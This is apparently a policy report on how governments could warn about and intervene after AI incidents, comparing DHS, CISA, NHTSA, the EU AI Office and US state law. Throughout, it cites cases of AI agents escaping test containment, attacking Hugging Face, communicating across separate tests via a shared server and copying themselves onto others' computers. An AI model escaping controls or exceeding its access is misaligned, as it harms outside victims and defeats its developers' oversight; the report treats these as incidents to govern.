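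*p* × 0.5 × 6,000 > 240, so *p* > 8 percent

If the same warning goes to 10,000 companies and each spends four hours on it, they spend 40,000 hours in total, far more than the 3,000 it could save on average even if the danger is certain. These numbers are made up, and they don't account for people tending to stop reading warnings after too many false alarms. But the example still shows why an agency can send a narrow warning on fairly weak evidence.

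Recipients can make the same judgment for themselves if the agency states in the warning how sure it is. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) has a checklist for companies that share information about attacks on AI systems, with items on how confident they are in the information and whether they learned it first-hand. An agency could include both details in its warnings.

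### The warnings DHS didn't issue before January 6

On January 6, 2021, rioters broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying the presidential election. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) is the only US intelligence agency with a specific legal duty to provide intelligence to state and local officials. According to DHS OIG's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022), I&A had found specific threats in the weeks before the attack but issued no intelligence product about them until January 8.

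On December 29 the office's counterterrorism analysts sent an urgent request for information to its collectors, who search social media and other public sources for threats. The analysts pointed out that the information would be worthless by January 7. Over the next few days, five collectors recorded posts about bringing weapons and attacking police and the Capitol. There is no evidence that any of the five drafted a report about those posts. Yet some collectors told one another they would stay home on January 6 to avoid violence.

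The inspector general blamed inexperience first. Of the 21 collectors, 16 had been in the job for less than a year, because many of their predecessors had left when the office moved to round-the-clock shifts. New collectors learned informally from colleagues, and one called this training "haphazard". The office introduced a formal course in September 2020, but two members of the team had put it together in a few weeks, while the department's training academy usually takes about six months to develop a course.

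The collectors also misapplied the reporting rules. They could report a post if it met any one of three tests:

- It contained a true threat or incitement to violence, and not hyperbole.
- It added to what the office knew about a known threat actor.
- It showed a risk of violence at a time of heightened threat.

The collectors thought nobody could storm the Capitol, so they dismissed the posts as hyperbole. The inspector general found no evidence that they had considered the heightened-threat test, although the office had issued more than 15 warnings about a heightened threat from domestic extremists. A senior official said the collectors weren't operating under a heightened threat at the time, so one part of the office was issuing warnings that another part didn't apply to its own work.

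Fear of criticism made the collectors even more cautious. In the summer of 2020, the office had been criticized for its reporting on journalists and peaceful protesters in Portland, Oregon. Managers reviewed 366 reports from that period and recalled 23. Of the team's 24 members, 22 later said the scrutiny had affected how they approached January 6. The office's earlier leaders had pushed collectors to report anything related to violence, while the new leaders wanted reports only on threats that collectors were confident were real.

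One collector did submit a report in time, about someone looking for a place where armed people could park in Washington. This is what happened to it:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| January 5, 8:59 a.m. | The collector submits the draft |
| 10:27 a.m. | A colleague decides that it doesn't meet the reporting rules |
| 10:54 a.m. | The collector says a department lawyer has cleared it by phone |
| January 6, 12:16 a.m. | The lawyers confirm this by email |
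| 2:15 p.m. | Rioters break into the Capitol |
| 5:22 p.m. | A supervisor requests a second review, by the office's oversight officer |
| January 7, 2:02 p.m. | The oversight officer clears the report |
| January 8 | A supervisor asks both reviewers to look again, and the office publishes it |

The lawyers reached a view in less than two hours. Most of the delay arose because a rule required both reviews for election-related reports and the supervisors, for reasons nobody could explain, waited 17 hours to request the second one.

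The counterterrorism analysts had a separate chance to warn people. They used a list of eight signs that a protest might turn violent, and found seven at least partly present for January 6. In September they had published a similar analysis for Portland that found only five. This time they briefed department leaders on the morning of the attack and sent the analysis to nobody outside the department. The official in charge said two days wasn't enough time to publish it, but the following week the office drafted and published an analysis in three days.

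It isn't clear that better warnings would have changed the outcome, and the office's staff disagree. The office emailed threat information to local partners at least five times, although three of those emails passed on an FBI report. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, GAO found that all ten federal agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats of violence. But a police chief with a published assessment that seven of eight warning signs are present is in a stronger position than one who sees scattered online posts.

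The office accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and stopped requiring outside review of collectors' reports before release. In a separate audit that July, DHS OIG (2022) found that the office was drafting new policies, revising its training and upgrading its technology, but that deficiencies still made it harder for the office to inform decision-makers about threats.

An AI agency could easily go through the same swing. If it sends a false alarm that embarrasses a developer, its analysts may want near certainty before they send another warning. The agency could guard against this by recording the warnings it decided not to send, along with the reasons, and checking later which of them it should have sent. It could also put a time limit on reviews, so that the duty officer could release an urgent draft if nobody objects within, say, four hours. Most warnings about AI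 agents wouldn't need to name or describe private individuals, but those that do should still wait for a full review, since Portland showed what can go wrong without one.

### Notices about ransomware

Ransomware gangs encrypt or steal an organization's data and demand money. They often spend hours or days inside a network before they do the damage, and since late 2022 CISA has used that time to warn victims. The process is simple:

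1. Somebody outside CISA spots a gang preparing an attack and sends a tip. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) credits security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies. Intelligence agencies also contribute, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
2. CISA works out whose network it is.
3. CISA's field staff contact the organization and tell it how to limit the damage, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts* describes. If the victim is abroad, that country's cyber response team delivers the notice.

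CISA sent more than 1,200 pre-ransomware notices in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. The total had passed 4,300 by August 2025, when CISA's Dave Stern discussed the program on a livestream. According to DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, the agency estimates that the notices may have prevented $9 billion in economic damage.

That is about $2.1 million per notice, which is believable for a hospital or a large company but seems high for a small school district. The estimate also depends on how many gangs would have carried out their attacks and how many recipients acted in time. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the notices would have prevented $900 million in damage, at very little cost to the government.

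The cost was low partly because Stern was the only CISA employee sending the notices. In the fall of 2025, DHS ordered him to take a job in Boston with the federal disaster agency or quit. He resigned on December 19. Sources told Cybersecurity Dive that many tips came from researchers who trusted him personally, and that private groups were reconsidering how they worked with CISA. CISA said at the time that the program "has not stopped", and one source said the agency was preparing several people to take over. CISA doesn't appear to have published any figures for 2026, so outsiders can't tell how well the program has worked since he left.

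A program like this would suit AI incidents that have identifiable victims. OpenAI in effect sent such a notice when it contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen passwords, although the attack had already happened. An AI agency could deliver notices on behalf of developers that don't know whom to call. At least two of its staff should know each source of tips, so that the tips don't stop when one of them leaves.

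### The catalog of exploited flaws

Since November 2021, CISA has also warned everyone at once through a public catalog of software flaws that attackers are using. It adds a flaw only if the flaw has an official identifier, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and users can take a clear step to address it. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so busy administrators can use the catalog to decide which ones to fix first. A binding order requires civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by a deadline, while everyone else can treat the catalog as advice.

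There is some evidence that organizations repair the listed flaws faster. CISA said in 2023 that federal agencies were fixing listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. In 2024 Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security, found that half of listed flaws were gone from the networks it scanned within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

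The catalog isn't the only reason these flaws get fixed, since those that attackers are using tend to get attention anyway. Bitsight also found that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than organizations that weren't bound by them, which suggests that the deadlines help too. Even so, Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited flaws still typically took three months to patch.

An AI agency could keep a similar catalog of control failures that have happened in practice. Each entry would describe what the agents did, the conditions they did it under, and a precaution that has worked somewhere. The agency would need to loosen CISA's requirement for a clear remedy, because nobody knows how to train an agent never to look for a way out of its restrictions. A partial precaution, such as running separate tests on separate servers, should be enough for an entry.

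### Sharing labels and classified information

Recipients of a warning need to know whom they can share it with. Cybersecurity organizations usually use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of labels that senders put on a document to limit further sharing. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
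| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The October guidance on control incidents carries the CLEAR label, for example. The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own. Others may stop sharing information with a company that ignores a label, but the company hasn't necessarily broken a law.

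One incident may call for several versions of a warning. In late May, an agency could have sent other developers' security teams the exact route that OpenAI's agents took, marked AMBER+STRICT, since their systems might have had the same hole. For universities and testing companies, it could have sent a GREEN version that left out the route but kept the advice about shared servers. It could have released a CLEAR version once developers had closed the hole.

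Classification is much stricter. The government decides who may see classified information, recipients need a security clearance, and leaking it is usually a crime. This protects spies and intercepted messages, but it can keep a warning from the people it is meant for. In December 2020, leaders of the DHS intelligence office's field staff paused reporting through unclassified systems because they feared the SolarWinds hackers had breached those systems. Field officers could still write reports on a classified system, but those reports had to meet different requirements, and state and local partners often had little or no access to that system. The inspector general recommended backup ways of sending out reports.

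The same could happen to a warning about foreign spies stealing model weights. The theft might matter to every developer, while only the way the government learned of it is secret. Intelligence agencies should write a version without the secret part at the same time as the classified one, because a developer's engineers can't act on a document that is waiting to be declassified. It would also help to give security clearances in advance to two or three people at each frontier developer.

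### Warning other AI developers

AI companies can already warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share three kinds of information, which the slides from NIST's May workshop list as follows:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to ignore its safety training
- threats, such as a method that hackers use to steal or manipulate models
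- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking or at helping to make weapons

OpenAI's discovery in late May fits these categories imperfectly, because it involved no outside attacker and the agents' hacking skill was only part of the problem. A company that wanted to share it could probably have called it a vulnerability, but a fourth category for control incidents would remove the doubt. It isn't public whether any member warned the others that spring.

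The forum has no part in mandatory reporting, which probably makes its members more open with one another. According to the slides, governments should avoid sharing arrangements that trigger reporting duties by accident. If an engineer's message to a competitor could trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, lawyers would want to approve every message. But the forum is a poor substitute for a public agency. Its members decide what to share about their own failures, and companies outside it, such as Hugging Face, may never hear about them.

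President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where companies would exchange warnings about threats. Many industries, including banking and electricity, already have an ISAC, but this would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector. It could help federal agencies quickly alert businesses to dangers such as malware that runs itself.

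The government doesn't appear to have opened the center yet. Before Nick Andersen became CISA's acting director, he told reporters that a draft memo on the center was going through other agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to create a parallel group. The center's stated purpose is AI security, so it might handle attacks on and by AI systems but not an agent that files visa applications by mistake. CISA's 2025 playbook explicitly excludes AI safety, including risks to human life, health and property, and refers companies to their own procedures for such cases.

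### Warning infrastructure operators, victims and the public

A power company or hospital needs to know whether an escaped agent could reach its systems and what to block, but it doesn't need to know why the agent escaped. CISA has the best contacts for sending these warnings, though those contacts have weakened since DHS closed its partnership council in 2025. In July 2026, CISA set up a framework called ANCHOR-CI to expand information sharing with operators, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026).

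But the White House left CISA out of its AI task force, which could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators, experts told Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Operators will have more reason to send reports if they get useful warnings in return, and CISA is the agency with the most experience sending them.

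Parnes (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair, since seven of the guidance's ten practices are about what developers should do inside their own systems. The guidance does ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it doesn't explain what a company should do if it finds a stranger's agent in its network.

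A short companion guide for victims would fill much of this gap. It could explain how to recognize an AI agent in a log, which records to keep, and whom to call if the agent's owner is unknown. For known victims, the agency should ask the developer for proof that it has told them, and tell them itself if the developer hasn't within a day or two. A phone call may be enough, as it was for the Philadelphia police to learn that their tip was false.

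The public needs a warning when people can protect themselves, for instance by changing a password or ignoring a kind of fake call. Otherwise, a public statement mainly serves accountability and can wait until the agency has the facts.

### When a warning could spread the danger

Attackers can learn how to do harm from some warnings. Software developers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the people who find a flaw report it privately and everyone who knows about it keeps quiet until a fix is ready. This period of silence is called an embargo. In October 2026 an embargo broke on two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

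The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a long delay in fixing one security flaw. A developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody knew a way to exploit it. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking something else. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". On August 11, 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over a server. Fixing it became the top priority, and the team planned to release the patches on October 22.

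*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies involved kept quiet because AI models can now quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack. On October 20, however, somebody posted the flaws' identification numbers on a forum. The post disappeared, but screenshots had already spread, and a security company then confirmed the flaws were real. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day.

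According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the person who posted the numbers didn't know about any restrictions. A sharing label can't do much once someone passes the information on without it.

Embargoes are also more likely to leak as more organizations join them. If each of *n* organizations has a chance *q* of leaking, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a 1 percent chance each, that is about 5 percent for five organizations and 39 percent for 50. The small number of frontier developers therefore makes an embargo among them easier to keep.

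*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the EU's computer emergency team and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the leak by issuing advisories before the patches existed. They told organizations to get ready to patch immediately, and the EU team suggested disconnecting exposed systems that couldn't be patched. This was a sensible response because it gave defenders something to do without giving attackers new information.

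*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) compares the rumors about two PHP flaws with the official advisories. Daubois found that people were right about how serious the flaws were, but the most widely shared temporary fix applied to only one of them. None of the articles he read mentioned the measure that the official advisory put first for the other flaw. If an agency stays silent after a leak, people will act on whatever advice they can find.

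Even after the official release, website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A good warning gives this information in its first few lines.

The harm done by the leak is hard to estimate. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on October 17, three days before the forum post, and that mass activity began only after the patches came out. That timing suggests that many attackers learned more from the patches than from the leak, since a patch shows which code was faulty.

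Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). By October 30, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Some attacks did succeed, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the response had been an overreaction. Nobody can settle that by counting the victims, because the precautions may be why there were so few.

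People also disagree about who may end an embargo. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a software supplier, of breaking its embargo. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard should have waited. The attempt on October 17 partly supports Chainguard, but one supplier's early fix protects its own customers and may show attackers how to target everyone else. The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began. An AI agency should write similar conditions into its embargoes and name the one person who decides whether they have been met.

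The biggest difference for AI is that a fix may never come. The PHP team needed ten weeks to repair its flaws once it knew how serious they were. A developer might need to retrain a model to change its behavior, and retraining might not work. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An agency that always waited for a fix would leave some dangers unannounced indefinitely.

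The agency can warn developers without helping criminals by separating the danger from the method. It could send a warning such as "Agents in separate tests have used a shared server to communicate" the same day, because every developer can use it and it would be little help to a criminal. A prompt that gets several models to explain how to make a pathogen should go only to developers who can block it, while others get a general notice that such prompts exist. Published details can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn how earlier agents got past their monitors.

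The agency could set a date by which it will review the embargo on the method itself, whether or not there is a fix by then. Many security researchers give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. That is plenty of time to close a hole in a test server, but it would be too short for a way to make a weapon, which the agency may never be able to publish.

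## Powers to intervene after a report

A company that gets a warning can still continue as before, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing in early July 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA have since advised developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume, but the advice is voluntary. A US agency that had known in July what OpenAI's teams knew could have urged the company to wait, but it is hard to name one that could have ordered it to wait.

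An agency has seven main ways to respond to a report, listed here roughly by force:

| Intervention | Evidence it needs | Legal authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | A report or a credible tip | None to ask; a statute to compel an answer |
| Recommend a fix | A plausible cause and a remedy likely to help | None |
| Require a corrective plan | Proof that a safeguard failed, even if nobody knows why | A statute, or a settlement the company has signed |
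| Restrict a use | Signs that one use is dangerous | A statute or a court order |
| Order withdrawal | Strong evidence of a serious risk that narrower limits won't remove | An explicit statutory power, normally with a right of appeal |
| Fine | Proof that the company broke a specific rule | A statute that sets both the duty and the penalty |
| Refer for prosecution | Signs of a crime, usually including intent | None to refer, but a criminal law has to cover the act |

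The order is rough because fines and prosecutions punish past conduct, while the other measures change what happens next. For example, a developer might well prefer a $1 million fine to losing its best model for a week.

If an AI agent involved in an incident is still active, the agency may need to restrict it before anyone understands what caused the incident. Legislators can authorize the agency to issue a short emergency order on thin evidence, which lapses after, say, 72 hours unless the agency finds more evidence.

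Criminal prosecution is poorly suited to control incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June 2026 executive order on AI directed the Justice Department to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Those laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. When an AI agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to access, prosecutors may find no person with the necessary intent. They can much more easily prosecute a company that lies about the incident afterward, as they did with a self-driving car company in San Francisco.

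### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required a form of AI incident report since June 2021. Its standing general order required about 100 vehicle makers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system or advanced driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Operators of fully automated cars also had to report less serious crashes every month.

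The companies didn't have to decide whether the software was to blame, so they had little room to argue that a crash fell below the threshold. NHTSA also didn't need a new law, because Congress had long ago given it the power to demand safety information from vehicle manufacturers and to seek fines from those that refused.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

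Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of the report it sent NHTSA that day and out of a follow-up report about ten days later. Cruise also met with officials to show them video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played all of it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

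Several authorities then acted:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise cars behave around pedestrians |
| October 24, 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars to change the software |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports and to submit a corrective plan |
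| November 2024 | Cruise admits to filing a false report and agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |

The Cruise case involved most of these interventions. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many miles its cars drove and to meet regularly with the agency for at least two years. But the fines totaled only about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The permit suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped all driverless service two days later, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. AI developers generally don't need a permit to train or test a model, so agencies usually have no permit to suspend.

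All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials, not for the crash itself. Officials could check Cruise's account against video and witness accounts, but an agency that gets an incomplete report about an AI agent may have nothing to compare it with.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes instead of one, they can leave out minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed a tow. The longer deadline is probably sensible, since a report written within a day is likely to have gaps. It wouldn't have helped with Cruise, whose staff already knew the fact missing from its report. NHTSA still polices the deadlines to some extent. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla attributed the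 delays to a fault in its data collection.

### A regulator that misses its own deadlines

Even strong legal powers depend on someone noticing the problem in time. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited NHTSA's defects office in 2015, after the office had failed for years to catch faulty General Motors ignition switches linked to more than 100 deaths. The auditors found that one employee did the first screening of drivers' complaints and set aside about 90 percent of them. On busy days 330 complaints arrived, which left less than a minute and a half for each, even if the employee spent a full eight hours on screening alone.

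In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that NHTSA's defects investigation office had improved its data systems but still missed its own targets for finishing investigations. The office also didn't consistently follow its procedures for deciding which problems to investigate first, or document the information it relied on. NHTSA had the legal power to demand records and order recalls throughout. A legislature that gives an AI agency similar powers should also set deadlines for using them. The law could, for example, give the agency two days to decide whether a report about an AI agent that is still running needs an emergency order, and require it to record its reasons if it decides against one.

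### CISA's emergency directives

CISA can act much faster than NHTSA, but only inside the government. When a known or reasonably suspected threat puts federal computer systems at serious risk, it can use an emergency directive to tell civilian agencies what to do. It doesn't have to prove anybody broke a rule. The directives don't bind the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, state governments or private companies.

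In January 2024, for example, CISA ordered agencies to protect their Ivanti remote-access devices because hackers were exploiting flaws in them. When the first measures proved inadequate, it gave agencies about 48 hours to disconnect the devices. Hackers broke into CISA's own chemical security system four days after the first directive, so even a binding order takes effect only once staff carry it out.

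CISA could probably use the same power to make civilian agencies disconnect an AI product that threatened their systems. That would protect the agencies, and the developer could lose some important customers, but it could still test the model and sell it to anyone else. So far the White House has asked for directives with a different purpose: the June order has Homeland Security use binding directives and other guidance to give agencies access to AI-enabled cybersecurity tools, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

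### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers over developers of general-purpose models, and they increase in steps:

1. It can request documents and information. A developer that refuses, or gives incorrect or misleading answers, risks a fine.
2. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.
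3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. It can restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

The European Commission, which the office is part of, can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

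These powers would have been poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach. The office could have asked OpenAI for its logs, and a false answer would have been risky for the company. But the power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns its place on the European market, and using it would not have stopped the internal tests in California during which OpenAI's agents escaped.

The office also has to hear about an incident before it can use any of these powers. Bastians and Herbosch point to two other OpenAI incidents, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI didn't report the first to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the second. Bastians and Herbosch think the unclear scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this.

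### What US states can do

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but has no explicit power under SB 53 to demand more information or order changes. The state's Attorney General can subpoena records in an investigation and sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, making certain false statements about risk, and not following the developer's own published safety framework. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

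A developer's published framework could be the more useful basis for enforcement, because the Attorney General would need to show only that the developer broke its own promise, not that anybody got hurt. This would apply, for example, if a developer promised to suspend testing after an escape but resumed it the next day. However, a developer can avoid such enforcement by promising less in its framework.

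SB 53 doesn't let anyone order a model off the market. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction under California's general law on unfair business practices, but would have to persuade a judge that behavior an AI agent wasn't instructed to carry out is an unfair business practice, which could take months.

### The White House's demand

In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies report and fix incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

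The legal basis for Trump's AI task force to intervene after an incident report is hard to find. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes the force as a group of advisers, and advisers to a president can't fine a company or take its model off the market. The force also builds on an accord that AI executives signed in September, which, Stan notes, Trump has called "morally binding". By November 12, Emil Michael was reporting progress on national standards for incident reports, but the force had not announced a final rule.

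Developers may comply anyway, because many want government contracts and few want a public quarrel with the White House. Anthropic told the force that its model's unauthorized activity had stopped. But unwritten obligations are easier to ignore or misunderstand. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration planned to keep its September framework for advanced AI secret, and that the companies consulted on it were essentially relying on memory. The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models still in testing. A court would be unlikely to uphold a penalty under rules the company couldn't read.

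Some federal agencies have powers the force could draw on. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions about their business, as it did with seven makers of AI chatbots in September 2025. It can also restrict how a company uses AI, as in a 2023 settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The commission's authority mainly covers unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is better suited to a harmful product than to an AI agent that escapes from a test.

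In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used another law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He could try to use the same act to require incident reports, though a developer might challenge this in court. Only Congress could provide a firmer legal basis. According to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace: The FRONTIER Act*, the bill would combine incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency authority. It would also override state law on three functions, so states could lose some of their powers in exchange.

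### A regime in three phases

The proposal for developers to write a "national security case" before they release a model also says what the government should do when something goes wrong. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, divides it into three phases:

1. Preparation. The developer writes the case, which determines what will count as an incident.
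2. Rapid response. Once it has the developer's 24-hour notice, the agency coordinates an emergency containment if one is needed.
3. Hardening defenses. The agency gets access to the model and its documentation to find the cause. It can then require changes from every relevant developer, including those that had no incident.

In most emergencies the developer would contain the incident, because it can shut down its agents and cancel their passwords within minutes. The agency would be more useful outside the company. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. An agency could have called each of the five or six frontier developers that day and asked them to search their logs for Hugging Face's addresses. OpenAI might then have realized several days before July 20 that the agents were its own. The agency would have needed only the developers' phone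 numbers and the power to request information.

Containment is harder if a model has copied itself to somebody else's computers. The agency would need hosting companies, some of them abroad, to shut down accounts quickly, and would have to agree with them beforehand on what proof they need. No agency can order an effective recall of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is the third-phase power to require changes across the industry. This power could be useful because a flaw in one company's sandbox may exist in others, but it depends on the agency finding the right cause. OpenAI and the outside researchers it invited disagreed about why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an order based on the wrong explanation would impose the same mistake on every developer. The agency could immediately order simple precautions, such as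 separate servers for separate tests, and recommend, rather than require, changes to training until the evidence improves.

Ortega's proposal covers only released models, though he notes that it could in principle extend to internal use. He bases it partly on aviation, where the NTSB investigates crashes and the FAA makes the rules, but he would give both jobs to one agency.

### Should the same agency punish?

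People who want to separate reporting from punishment argue that nobody will report mistakes to an agency that might fine them. Some evidence comes from Denmark, where parliament in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes promptly. The country's air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The new system may also have encouraged people to report more trivial events, so the number of useful reports probably rose by less.

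The opposing argument is that companies ignore an agency that can only make recommendations. The NTSB began urging railroads to install automatic braking after a train collision in 1969, but it never had the power to order it, and most railroads didn't install it. Congress required it in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020. Recent AI incidents also give little reason to rely on companies' goodwill. The Express Tribune reported that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

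Both arguments are right about different things. The fear of a fine for the accident discourages reporting, while the fear of a fine for hiding it encourages reporting. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company *C* in lawsuits and lost business. If the company hides it, there is a chance *q* that it comes out anyway, in which case the company pays *C* plus a fine *F*. Reporting is cheaper if:

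*q*(*C* + *F*) > *C*, so *F* > *C*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If disclosure would cost a company $20 million and the company sees a 25 percent chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $60 million to deter concealment. California's maximum of $1 million would work only if the chance of discovery were above 95 percent. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, and would work if the chance were above about 3 percent. The company's figures are invented, and concealment can have consequences beyond the fine, as Cruise found. But a state with low fines should probably focus on raising the chance of discovery, for instance by protecting employees who come forward.

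### Ways to split the work

The simplest design gives the two jobs to different agencies, as aviation does with NASA, the NTSB and the FAA. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal, so that they are not ignored. An AI investigator without enforcement powers could get the same right to an answer from both regulators and developers, though a company could still give its reasons and do nothing, as railroads have done.

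A regulator can also separate report collection from enforcement within one agency. The FAA enforces aviation rules, but Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programs there for different groups of aviation workers. Separating the two jobs internally costs less than creating a new agency, but it relies on the regulator keeping its promises. The Cyber Safety Review Board had trouble with victims who thought it was too close to CISA, which suggests that a new agency would have to earn trust slowly.

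The cyber reporting law CIRCIA gives much stronger protection to reports that companies file on time than to information CISA obtains by subpoena. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it first asks for the information. CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, and if the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can take it to court. CISA can pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators, so a company that waits for a subpoena loses protection even if it never pays a fine.

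This last design would probably suit AI best, because there are too few specialists to staff several agencies. The agency that receives reports could demand information, penalize missing or false reports, and issue short emergency orders. Another body, such as a state attorney general, would decide whether to impose fines for the underlying failure, and would have to build its case from its own evidence. If this design had been in place in July 2026, the agency could have kept OpenAI's test stopped for a few days without first deciding whether the company had done anything wrong.

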